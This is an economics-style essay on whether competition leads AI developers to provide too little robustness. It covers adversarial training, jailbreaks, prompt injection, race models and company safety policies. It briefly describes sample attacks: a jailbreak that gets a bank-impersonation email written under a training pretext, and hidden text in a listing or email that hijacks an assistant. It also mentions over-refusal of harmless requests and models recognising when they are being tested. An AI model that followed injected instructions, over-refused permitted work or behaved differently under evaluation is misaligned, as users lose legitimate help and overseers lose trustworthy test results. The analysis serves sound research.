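# Do competing AI developers provide too little robustness?

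## What robustness costs, and what "too little" means

Robustness is how reliably an AI system behaves as its developer intended when an input is hostile or unusual. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to large language models, which write text and increasingly carry out tasks for users. Each company decides how much to spend on making its models robust. Robustness costs the company money and can make the product worse for ordinary customers, so some people who work on AI safety expect competing firms to invest too little in it and leave the rest to researchers who want to prevent harm. Others expect the market to provide most of the robustness needed, because a developer whose model fails in public risks embarrassment, lawsuits and the loss of business customers. Deciding between these views requires knowing what robustness costs and what would count as too little.

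### Hostile inputs, strange inputs and safeguards

Adversarial robustness is robustness against someone who is trying to make the system fail. Spam filters face such attackers every day. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, the attacker takes an email that a filter would catch and appends ten tokens (short fragments of text) chosen to get it past the filter, though any human reader would still recognize it as spam.

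Long-tail robustness means handling inputs that nobody designed to cause trouble but that are too rare for a system to have learned properly. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, illustrate it with stop signs. A self-driving car has to recognise a stop sign that is tilted, half hidden or made of lights, and ignore one on a shirt or one that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Hendrycks and colleagues grant that developers have incentives to make systems partly robust, but they think those incentives don't extend to rare events outside past experience.

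Most of the public argument about the robustness of language models is about two kinds of attack. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer meant it to refuse. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for an email that impersonates a bank, and it refuses. If they ask again, claiming that the email is for a staff training course, and the chatbot writes it, the claim was a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak works across a class of forbidden requests, so whoever finds one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each request.

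A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email. The user is the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as a form of social engineering, like phishing. In OpenAI's example, a user asks an AI to research apartments, and hidden text in one listing leads the AI to recommend it over a better one. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, gives a hypothetical case where a planted email causes an assistant to send a resignation message instead of the out-of-office reply its owner wanted.

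Nobody has a complete defense against prompt injection. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reported OpenAI's view that the problem may never be fully solved, and according to CyberScoop the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has given a similar warning. If they are right, developers can make their systems more robust to prompt injection but never completely so, and each developer has to decide when to stop spending on further improvements.

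A safeguard is any measure that prevents or limits misuse of a model, whether the developer trains it into the model or places it around the model. One common safeguard is the safety classifier, a smaller model that screens requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. If a teenager asks a homework app about pipe bombs and gets a stock message instead of an answer, a safety classifier has probably blocked the exchange. If a nurse asks how much paracetamol would harm a small child and gets the same message, that is a false positive, meaning a harmless request that a safeguard blocks. When the main model itself declines a harmless request, people also call it over-refusal. A provider can use a fallback, which sends a blocked request to a less capable model instead of refusing it.

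### Where the idea of a trade-off came from

The belief that robustness involves a trade-off predates today's chatbots and comes from image recognition. In 2013 researchers described how changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mislabel it. Many defences followed, but most failed as soon as somebody attacked them seriously. One that held up was the form of adversarial training described in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017).

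Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, θ, to minimize its average loss L (a measure of error) on labelled pictures. Mądry and colleagues alter the pictures before each adjustment. For each picture x with label y, their method searches for the change δ that makes L(θ, x + δ, y) as large as possible, subject to a limit ε on how much any pixel may change. The search takes small steps, each of which shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the loss and then brings any that exceed the limit back within it. The training step then adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the altered picture. The resulting network has a low average loss over worst cases as well as typical ones.

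They tried adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network labelled 95.2% of ordinary test pictures correctly after normal training and 87.3% after adversarial training. Under a strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, the adversarially trained network labelled 45.8% correctly. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) puts the normally trained network's accuracy under attack at 3.5%. Adversarial training therefore raised accuracy under attack by about 42 points and lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 8.

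Adversarial training also took a great deal of computing. A seven-step search on each picture makes training take roughly eight times as much computation, and Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, put the slowdown at 3 to 30 times. They removed nearly all of it by reusing calculations from the training step in the search. Their network took 785 minutes to train, against 5,418 for the older method, and matched its accuracy under attack. Within two years, engineers had nearly eliminated the extra computing on this task, but the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures was still only 86.0%, against 95.0% for a normally trained network.

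*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that the lost accuracy might be unavoidable. The proof concerns an artificial task with two possible labels. One feature of each input agrees with the label 95% of the time, and the attacker's small changes cannot disguise it. Many other features are each only weakly correlated with the label, but their average gives the right answer more than 99% of the time. A classifier built purely for accuracy will rely on that average. An attacker can reverse the average by shifting each weak feature slightly toward the wrong label, and the classifier is then almost always wrong.

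By the theorem, if the strong feature is right with probability p, a classifier with error rate e on ordinary inputs can be right under attack at most e × p/(1 − p) of the time. For p = 0.95, the multiplier is 19. A classifier that is 99% accurate on ordinary inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under attack, while one that is 96% accurate can reach 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate both on ordinary inputs and under attack.

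Their experiments also show that models lose more ordinary accuracy as protection increases. On CIFAR-10, training against an attacker who could change each pixel by 2 brightness levels lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.6 points. The loss was 5.7 points against 4 levels and 12.6 points against 8.

Other researchers doubted that the conflict is built into real data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, showed that the classes in standard image collections lie far enough apart for a single classifier to be both accurate and robust, and they blamed the loss of accuracy on the training methods. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* constructs an intermediate case, in which one classifier is best on both counts but adversarial training may need more data to find it. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness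 and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, proved that for sufficiently flexible classifiers with two labels, the boundary between the labels need not move from its ideal place by more than the order of ε or √ε to gain robustness, depending on how regular the ideal boundary is. This limit on distance does not convert directly into an error rate.

Despite the theory, the gap still exists in practice. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 184 adversarially trained image models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The robust models scored 3.5 to 17.5 points lower on average, depending on the test, and only two beat their counterparts, each by less than half a point. About half of these comparisons use a similar design because no figure was available for the exact one. Among exact matches alone, the average loss was 4 to 14 points.

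*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) called the loss a "robustness tax". Bunzel prefers to compare it to an insurance premium. He suggests that a business might accept a loss of 2 points, but that a loss of 10 would make the model unusable. Insurance seems the better comparison because a buyer can choose how much cover to take.

### Three costs in language models

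These percentages don't carry over to chatbots, because a chatbot's answer has no single right label and its developer can protect it without retraining it. But defences for chatbots have side effects too. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined eleven defences against jailbreaks and sorted their side effects into worse task performance, over-refusal and the extra compute needed to run the model.

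Some defences can reduce accuracy because they reword the user's request, or break it into unusual fragments, before the model processes it. This can spoil a difficult question about health or law as easily as a carefully built attack. Defences can also make the model less helpful by leaving harmless requests unanswered, especially if the model inspects each request for bad intent before replying. The added compute is the most visible of the three effects, because a second model that checks every answer has to run every time, and a defence that processes several altered copies of each request multiplies the work.

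Adversarial training also has a version for text. In FAR.AI's spam study, researchers attacked a classifier, added the attacks to its training examples with the correct labels, retrained it, and repeated the cycle. Larger models learned faster from this training, but each round also took proportionally more compute.

Zhang and colleagues found that a defence's drawbacks depend largely on its type. For example, a simple rule that rejects statistically odd text is cheap to run and does little damage to complex reasoning, while methods that process a request in several rounds are the most expensive to run. A developer therefore has some choice over which drawbacks to accept, though any serious safeguard also takes staff time and delays releases.

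That choice also determines who bears the burden. The developer pays for compute. Lost accuracy and wrongly refused requests hurt customers first, and hurt the developer only to the extent that customers complain, use the product less or leave.

### When a firm buys less than society would want

An externality is a harm or benefit that falls on people other than those who made the decision. If a criminal jailbreaks a model and uses it to write software that shuts down a hospital, the patients are harmed even though they had no say in the developer's safeguard budget. The developer usually bears some of the harm too, through paying damages, losing customers or doing repair work. Its private share is the fraction of the total harm that it bears. A firm with a private share of 100% would weigh the harm exactly as society does, while a firm with a share of zero would have no financial reason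 to prevent it.

Underprovision means that a little more robustness would save society more than it costs. An example with invented figures shows how a sensible firm can provide too little.

The firm has revenue of $10 billion a year. A new safeguard would cost it 3% of that, or $300 million a year, and would cut the yearly chance of a $50 billion harm from 2% to 0.5%. Society's expected saving is 1.5% of $50 billion, or $750 million a year, so the safeguard would leave society $450 million better off. But the firm bears only 10% of any harm, so its own expected saving is $75 million. Because this is less than the $300 million cost, the firm declines the safeguard, even if no one there is reckless or ignorant of the danger.

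Three separate changes would alter the answer.

| Invented case | Firm's expected gain per year | Firm's cost per year | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case, private share 10% | $75m | $300m | Declines |
| Private share rises to 40% | $300m | $300m | Breaks even |
| Cost falls to 0.5% of revenue | $75m | $50m | Adopts |
| Customers who value the safeguard bring $225m in extra profit | $300m | $300m | Breaks even |

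In the two break-even cases, one more dollar of gain would make the purchase worthwhile. In general, the firm should adopt a safeguard when s × ΔP × H + R is greater than C, where s is the private share, ΔP the fall in the yearly probability of the harm, H the size of the harm, R the extra profit from customers who value the safeguard, and C the cost. Lawsuits and public embarrassment raise s. Cheaper engineering lowers C, as it did when Shafahi and colleagues cut the training time for robust image models. Business customers who compare providers before they sign raise R.

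The private share may be harder to change than the table suggests. Forty per cent of a $50 billion harm is $20 billion, or two years of this firm's revenue, and a firm can go bankrupt before it has paid that much. To the extent that the extra profit comes from customers paying for protection already counted in the $750 million, it is a transfer from them to the firm, which affects the firm's decision but doesn't change the total for society.

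Whether the safeguard is worth buying also depends on how well it works, and harms on this scale are too rare for anyone to estimate the probabilities from past cases. If the safeguard cut the yearly chance of harm only from 2% to 1.5%, the expected saving would be $250 million, less than its $300 million cost. Society would then be better off without it, whatever the firm's private share.

So the right amount of robustness is less than the maximum. Suppose the firm has bought the original safeguard and is now offered another, which also costs $300 million and would cut the yearly chance from 0.5% to 0.4%. The second safeguard would save only $50 million, so a regulator who cares only about the public interest should turn it down.

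The cost of a safeguard also includes users' losses. Suppose the original safeguard would block many harmless requests, and the people making them would lose $500 million a year in work they couldn't do or had to do some other way. Including the firm's $300 million, society would give up $800 million to save $750 million. Society would be better off without the safeguard, so a firm that refused it for purely selfish reasons would have made the right choice. Evidence that a developer passed up a safeguard is therefore not enough to show underprovision, because we also need to know how the safeguard would have affected users.

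A firm can also provide too much robustness. If the same firm's private share were 50%, its expected saving would rise to $375 million, enough to justify the $300 million. It would then install a safeguard that leaves society $50 million worse off, unless it lost more than $75 million in profit from blocked users.

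## The case that competition leaves robustness short

The firm in those examples had no rivals. Many people who expect developers to provide too little robustness think competition makes the problem worse. They argue that making a model more robust takes time or reduces its performance, and that customers will leave over small differences because rival models are close substitutes. Much of the harm from a failure also falls on other people. Each developer therefore provides less robustness than society would want, and perhaps less than it would choose itself if it could hold its rivals to the same standard.

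Another example with invented figures shows how a firm can end up with less robustness than it would prefer. Two firms sell similar models. A safeguard would cost each firm $50 million a year and save it $75 million a year in expected losses from failures, so either firm would adopt it if it had no rival. But the safeguard blocks some harmless requests, and if only one firm adopts it, customers worth $60 million a year in profit will move to the other. If both adopt it, those customers gain nothing by moving, so they stay. The table shows one firm's yearly gain compared with neither firm adopting the safeguard.

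| | Rival adopts | Rival declines |
|---|---|---|
| Firm adopts | $25m | −$35m |
| Firm declines | $60m | $0 |

The firm earns more by declining, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same figures, so both decline, although each would be $25 million better off if both adopted. Economists call this a collective action problem, or a race to the bottom when everyone cuts safety.

The $75 million in this example is only the firm's own loss. Competition can therefore stop a firm from buying even the robustness that would pay for itself, which adds to the shortfall that comes from ignoring harm to others.

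### When markets keep products safe

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, developed the argument in detail in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They wrote about responsible development in general, which includes making systems safe (they reliably work as intended) and secure (they have limited potential for misuse or subversion), and robustness is part of both.

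The argument begins with the standard economic view that markets push firms to make safe products. For this to work, a company has to know how safe its product is. Customers have to be able to find out too, either before they buy or from other buyers' experience, and they have to care enough to pay more for a safer product or avoid less safe ones. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years then has good reason to protect its reputation and avoid lawsuits.

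Askell and colleagues expect these conditions to hold less well for AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a neural network is, and its developer may be overconfident, since nobody can try every possible input. The people harmed are often not the buyers. For example, if a court buys software that predicts which defendants will reoffend, biased predictions hurt the defendants more than the court. And a large enough disaster could cost more than the company or its insurer could pay.

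Those problems would arise even with only one AI company, but a race to the bottom requires several companies and a large reward for finishing first. If one company cuts its safety work to move faster, it improves its own chances of winning and reduces its rivals' chances, which gives them a reason to cut too. In the worst case, this continues until winning is barely worth the risk even for the winner. Askell and colleagues expect the pressure to be greatest when the leading companies are close together, since a company with a long lead has time to be careful.

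Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they don't race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customer demand already make drug companies pay for more of the harm they cause. These pressures set a minimum level of safety, and companies compete above it. The same could happen in AI, so their argument doesn't imply that competition always leads to unsafe products. They also point out that some collective action problems are good for the public. In a price war, every firm would prefer higher prices, but customers benefit because the firms can't agree to raise them.

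Askell and colleagues are also cautious about the value of being first. A company that enters a market late can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that these advantages often outweigh those of going first. If this holds for AI, companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. The researchers therefore describe their paper as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios. They also assume that companies care only about profit, which they don't believe, to see how bad the incentives could be.

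Whether companies can escape the race depends partly on trust, but in the table above, no amount of trust would help. Suppose the firm thinks its rival will adopt the safeguard with probability p. Its expected gain, in millions of dollars, is 25p − 35(1 − p), or 60p − 35, if it adopts and 60p if it declines. Declining is therefore better by $35 million at every value of p.

Suppose the two firms sign an agreement under which a firm that declines while the other adopts must pay a $50 million penalty. The expected gain from declining falls to 10p, and adopting is better if p is above 0.7. Trust now matters, because a firm will adopt the safeguard if it is 80% sure its rival will too, but not if it is only 60% sure. Companies also deal with each other repeatedly and can retaliate against one that breaks its word, so this single-round example probably makes cooperation look harder than it is.

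### Release now, or test first?

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models part of the argument mathematically. Two companies each have a new AI system that may be unsafe, and each can release its system in either of two periods. A company that releases in the first period finds out for certain whether its system is safe. If it isn't, a catastrophe follows, and the company pays for part of the damage and withdraws the system. A company that waits can spend the first period on beta testing, which sometimes detects an unsafe system and never flags a safe one as unsafe.

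One further assumption is that the first company to release a safe system keeps more than half the market when its rival arrives, perhaps because it has learned from its users' data or because switching is inconvenient. Another is that the two companies' risks may be correlated. Developers build their models by similar methods, so if one system has a dangerous flaw, the other is more likely to have it too.

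Choi and colleagues compare what the competing companies do with what would maximize their combined profit. They focus on cases where releasing a system in the first period loses money on average in that period. If beta testing is perfect, combined profit is highest when both companies wait, since they can learn everything from testing that they would learn from an early release. But each is tempted to go first to take a larger share of the later market. Going first has this advantage only if both systems turn out to be safe, because otherwise there is no rival to keep out.

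Suppose each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe. A safe system with no competition earns the whole market's profit of 1 unit per period, and an unsafe one costs its maker 1 unit. A company that releases alone in the first period can therefore expect to lose 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 units in that period. If the risks are independent, both companies' systems are safe with probability 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. A first mover that keeps 70% of the market has 20 percentage points more than an equal share, so its expected gain from going first is about 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04 units, which is too little to cover the loss. These figures are invented, but the results in the table follow from the model's formulas.

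| Are the risks correlated? | First mover's later share | Expected gain from going first | What the companies do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 70% | 0.04 | Both wait |
| No | 80% | 0.06 | Both wait or both release |
| Completely | 80% | 0.14 | Both release |

In the middle case, each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A company that releases alongside its rival serves only half the market, so its expected loss is 0.05, and a gain of 0.06 is enough to cover it. A company that releases alone has an expected loss of 0.10, which is more than the gain. Both companies therefore wait if each expects the other to wait, but if each expects the other to release, both release and end up worse off. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out. Correlation makes a race more likely because it raises the chance that both systems are safe, from 20% to 45% in this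 example.

Competition can also make companies wait too long to release. If beta tests are unreliable and the risks are highly correlated, a rival's release gives a company its best evidence about whether its own system is safe, and that evidence is free. Each company may then wait for the other to go first, even though their combined profit would be higher if they released. Choi and colleagues solved the model in detail for cases like the example, where an unsafe system loses its maker as much as a safe one earns. In these cases, as the chance that a system is unsafe rises, the typical problem changes from racing to excessive waiting. Above about 73%, neither problem arises, because the companies wouldn't release early even if they cooperated.

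This waiting is excessive only from the companies' point of view. Choi and colleagues find that when a catastrophe would greatly harm society, the public is usually best served if neither company releases early. They also derive the level of liability that would align the companies' joint interests with society's, but that level wouldn't remove each company's advantage from going first.

### More companies, more speed

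Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study how companies divide their resources between speed and safety, rather than when they release their systems. The companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Resources put into speed improve a company's chance of building AGI first, while those put into safety slow it down but lower the risk of what the paper calls doom, a catastrophe that could threaten humanity's existence.

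If the industry's total resources are fixed and more companies share them, each company puts a larger fraction into speed. This raises both total speed and the risk of doom if someone builds AGI. Once there are enough companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In the University of Chicago public policy school's account of the work (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explained that a company that stays out of the race still suffers if another causes a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

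People often complain that AI executives warn the technology could be disastrous while spending billions of dollars to build it. The executives could be sincere, because a company that would prefer a slower race may still lose by slowing down alone. For the same reason, it may want regulation that binds its competitors too.

Giving each company more computing power always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the risk of doom also depends on the number of companies. It lowers the risk when there are few, because they spend enough of the computing power on safety, and raises it when there are many. A government that restricts computing power to make AI safer could therefore increase the risk in a market with few companies.

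### How much danger does one lab count?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the reasons AI companies move too fast. In its main example, three labs each decide what share of their computing power to spend on making their models more capable. A catastrophe at any of them would destroy the business of all three. The lab that finishes first has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

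Slowing down gives safety researchers more time before each new advance, so in Gan's example it lowers the danger. Gan asks how much an extra month would have to lower it before a lab would accept the delay. The lab loses a little by waiting, because money later is worth less than money now. Gan puts this at 0.25% a month. If all three labs delayed together under a common rule, they would accept another month whenever it cut the danger by at least that much. (Gan measures danger by adding up the monthly rates of catastrophe, so a cut of 0.25% means a fall of 0.0025 in that total.)

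A lab that decides for itself requires a much larger reduction of about 8.3%, roughly 33 times what the labs would require under a common rule. The extra danger from speeding up threatens all three businesses, but the lab counts only the threat to its own, so it needs three times the reduction, or 0.75%, to make up for the lost money. It also doesn't want to fall behind in the contest for the prize, which adds another 7.5 percentage points.

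Gan's general formula for a competing lab is Nr + κ(N − 1)π. N is the number of labs and r is the monthly cost of waiting. κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three labs, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, so the contest term, κ(N − 1)π, is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%.

In the example, the competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that can automate software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Under a common rule they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%. If the prize no longer depended on speed but each lab still ignored the danger to the others, the chance would be 12%. If the labs still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger it created, the chance would be 33%. Either change removes most of the risk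 because the two incentives multiply each other. A lab that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will speed up for a third of the reward it would otherwise need.

The percentages are only illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of κ that makes competing labs spend half their computing power on research. The contest's large share of the 8.3% results mostly from that choice. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead, the gap between racing and a common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21, and the contest accounts for less than half of the gap on average.

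Two models differ somewhat on how much one careful company can achieve. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a company that convincingly commits to going slowly should lead its rivals to slow down too, and all of them can benefit. In Gan's main example, one lab cuts its research almost to nothing, but its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement from a rule that binds all three. Gan also shows that a little restraint may lead rivals to speed up if the prize is small enough relative to the rest of their business.

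### From speed to robustness

Choi and colleagues study release dates, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat safety as a single thing that companies can buy more or less of. Gan studies AI that escapes human control, and keeps safety spending fixed in the main example. None of the three models includes jailbreaks, prompt injections or safeguards that block customers' harmless requests, so we need reasons to think that robustness works in a similar way before we apply the results to it.

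Competing developers have some reasons to provide too little robustness. Finding jailbreaks before release means letting people attack the model first, which delays the release much as beta testing does. Adversarial training uses staff and computing power that could go into a more capable model. And most of the harm from a jailbreak can fall on outsiders, like the hospital patients in the earlier example.

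But developers can do a lot of robustness work after release. If attackers find a new jailbreak, the company can retrain its safety classifier without taking the model off sale or falling behind competitors, though this doesn't help people the jailbreak has already harmed. The race argument is therefore stronger for work that has to come before release, such as testing whether a model would help someone make a weapon, than for work that can wait until a problem appears.

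A developer also learns less about robustness from early release than it would about safety in the model by Choi and colleagues, where one period on the market shows whether a product is safe. A language model can go months without a serious jailbreak because nobody has tried the right attack, so a rival that waits and watches may wrongly conclude that its own similar model is safe.

In Gan's model, a lab also gets no benefit from serving customers, so it can't win business by being more robust or lose it by refusing too many requests. Real companies can do both. If enough customers prefer a robust AI model, competition could increase spending on robustness, but Gan's calculations don't show how likely that is.

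The dilemma also depends on how much profit a firm loses to its rival by adopting a safeguard alone, which was $60 million in the example with two firms. If the loss were only $20 million, a firm would gain $5 million overall by adopting alone. If its rival had already adopted, it would gain $25 million by adopting too and $20 million by declining. Both firms would therefore adopt the safeguard without any agreement. The dilemma appears only when the loss is more than $25 million, so cheaper safeguards and fewer false positives could remove it even if the firms remained fierce competitors.

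Companies may also respond to better safety by taking more risks elsewhere. In Gan's model, when every lab raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs increase their research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but the faster research offsets part of the benefit. Something similar could happen if better safeguards made a developer more willing to release powerful models quickly.

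### Weaker promises and shorter tests

People who think this is already happening often point to changes in companies' safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes the safeguards it requires for models with dangerous capabilities. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust those requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

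Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. From October 2024 the policy also said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if another leading developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent measures. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause. It reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

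Both changes fit the race argument, since each company made its own precautions depend more on what its rivals do. The companies' stated reasons fit it too. If one lab's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would, as in Gan's example, a company can sincerely believe that stopping alone would do little good. But a company that simply wanted to move faster would probably give the same explanation, so we can't tell from the explanation alone which motive a company has.

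Neither change shows that a model has become easier to jailbreak. OpenAI's clause allows it to lower its requirements but doesn't mean it has done so. Anthropic's old promise was about when to stop development, and a company can keep developing models while improving its defenses against jailbreaks. The changes are better evidence that companies feel pressure from rivals than that they have already cut back on robustness in response.

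Testing is more directly connected to robustness. Axios published *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* soon after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Some outside testers told Axios that they had far less time than before to examine models ahead of release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often had to share one limited connection to the model with other testers, so they hit its usage limits before they could run large evaluations. With less time and access, they are likely to miss more weaknesses.

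Competition is probably part of the reason, but the testers described other problems too. Larger tests cost more, and models have become better at recognizing when someone is testing them. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organization METR, said testing periods are short and access is limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. Axios didn't report how many testers had lost time or how many weaknesses they missed as a result. The testers' accounts support the claim that outside testing has become harder, but they don't show how much robustness the public has lost.

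Companies have also tried to set common standards. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for each company to have internal safety controls, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. Gan argues that it won't slow the race, because every lab can still choose its own speed. It could do more for robustness if auditors look closely at safeguards, but a company that skimps on them would still gain customers.

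### Don't developers share the risk?

The first of two common objections to this argument is that AI is like other industries, because most products can harm people who didn't buy them. In 2018, Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles because of a possible brake problem that could have endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. Few people would conclude from this that car companies are in a race to the bottom, and most AI executives, like other executives, seem to want profit and market share.

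The comparison is fair, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the objectors draw. Car and drug companies face regulators, courts and experienced customers. If Askell and colleagues are right, those pressures are why competition hasn't driven safety in these industries down to an unacceptable level. AI companies could behave just as well under similar pressures. The fact that side effects are common doesn't show whether AI companies already face such pressures, which depends on law and markets.

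The other objection is that AI developers have an unusually strong reason to be careful, since a disaster that destroyed the economy or killed everyone would hurt them too. Askell and colleagues partly agree. They say that companies won't treat a disaster as someone else's problem if it harms them or their customers, but may still give it too little weight.

Competing AI developers may provide far too little robustness. If a company worth $500 billion caused a disaster that cost the world $50 trillion, its owners would bear only 1% of the loss, even if the company were wiped out. The people who run it would also care about their own lives and families, and many would care about strangers. But an executive who weighs only the danger to people close to her still ignores the danger to nearly everyone else.

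Gan's calculation shows that the problem remains even if we consider only the labs' own losses. All three labs lose everything in a catastrophe, but each still ignores the danger that its speed creates for the other two. The problem is worse once we add Dziuda's point about companies that stay out of the race. A company considers how much its own choice would change the danger, which may not be much if its rivals are likely to cause a disaster anyway. Companies may also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and the least worried one can pressure all the others.

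The objection is strongest for a company far ahead of its rivals, because its own choices would create most of the danger and it could slow down without losing its lead. The objection is weakest for the smaller harms that jailbreaks and prompt injections can cause. If a criminal uses a jailbroken model to defraud pensioners, the developer's executives are not in danger themselves, so they have a selfish reason to prevent the fraud only if it could lead to lost customers, lawsuits or bad publicity.

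## The case that the market pays for robustness

Some people expect the market to provide most of the robustness society needs, because a serious failure usually costs a developer more in lost customers, lawsuits and bad publicity than preventing it would have. Their argument doesn't assume that executives care about victims such as defrauded pensioners, or that developers pay for all the harm they cause.

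### What a failure costs the developer

If a chatbot tells a reporter how to build a bomb, the story names the developer and reaches customers who have never heard of jailbreaks. These customers can't easily tell whether the flaw affects the product they use, and they can switch to a rival model that does much the same thing. The race argument also depends on customers being able to switch, but a customer who would leave over a few refused requests might leave over a scandal too.

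Business customers have a more direct reason to care about robustness. Suppose a bank wants to use an AI agent, a model that can take actions as well as write text, to read its customers' emails and arrange payments. Anyone who can email the bank can then attempt a prompt injection, and the bank may lose money if it works. A sensible bank won't deploy the agent until it believes strangers can't hijack it, so robustness is part of what it pays for.

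The law can add to a developer's costs. A criminal who used a jailbroken model may have no money, but the developer has plenty, so victims have a good reason to sue it. Regulators can fine a developer or restrict what it sells. To the extent that courts and regulators impose these costs, the developer pays for harm to outsiders. A developer also loses sales while a model is suspended, as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was in 2026.

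These costs don't have to be enormous to matter. In the earlier example, the firm that declined a $300 million safeguard would have broken even on it with $225 million of extra profit. At a 50% profit margin, that means winning or keeping customers worth $450 million in revenue, or 4.5% of the firm's $10 billion total. A moderate number of cautious banks and hospitals could provide that much revenue.

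Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that putting safety first assured corporate buyers that Anthropic's models were less risky than its competitors' (Fortune, 2026). An executive's account of why customers buy his product is weak evidence of their reasons. Amodei has also said that safety work makes commercial pressure "even harder", according to Fortune's *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026). Both statements could be true, since a safeguard can win some customers and still be expensive.

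### Would the worst misuse be bad for business?

Some AI safety researchers extend the argument to serious misuse. Large-scale cybercrime or mass persuasion through a developer's servers would probably take a huge number of requests. The public would probably notice before the damage became catastrophic, and governments could then heavily restrict access to powerful models, which could take away much of the developer's business. A developer that wants to keep its revenue and influence therefore has a selfish reason to invest heavily in preventing misuse.

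The commercial argument is less convincing for biological weapons. A terrorist might need far fewer requests, and the first public sign of trouble could be the outbreak. Researchers who defend the argument reply that developers could remove much of the dangerous biology from a model's training data, and that a terrorist would still face practical obstacles in the laboratory. Other experts consider the risk large. The argument also applies only to models that stay on the developer's servers, because someone who steals a model can run it without the developer's safeguards.

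The commercial argument is also weaker if governments respond to one company's failure by restricting the whole industry, because careful companies then lose business too. The company that failed bears only part of the commercial damage it causes, much as each lab in Gan's model ignored the danger to the other labs' businesses. The argument works best when the public and the government can tell whose model failed and punish that company alone.

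### Why a firm would keep its promises

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when a good reputation should keep a firm honest. They imagine a market where no courts enforce promises and managers care only about money. Buyers can't fully judge a product's quality before paying. But if a firm cheats one buyer, every buyer knows by the next period, and none of them will trust its promises of high quality again.

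Klein and Leffler show that even such well-informed buyers don't keep every firm honest if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making a good product. A firm that earns nothing above its costs has no future profit to lose, so it does better by selling a bad product at the good product's price and then leaving the market. Buyers expect this and will pay only for the quality they can check in advance, so no firm makes the better product, even if many people would gladly pay what it costs.

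A price above cost gives a firm a reason to keep its promise. A firm that earns this premium from repeat customers will keep its promise if the premium's total future value, in today's money, is greater than the one-time gain from cheating. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to protection money that buyers pay for honest treatment.

Suppose an AI developer earns an extra $200 million a year from customers who trust its model to be robust. At a discount rate of 5% a year, this income is worth $200 million ÷ 0.05, or $4 billion. The developer could save $1 billion once by neglecting robustness, but it would lose the $4 billion when customers noticed, so it invests in robustness. Neglecting robustness would be profitable only if the extra income fell below $50 million a year.

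The next table changes one of these invented figures at a time.

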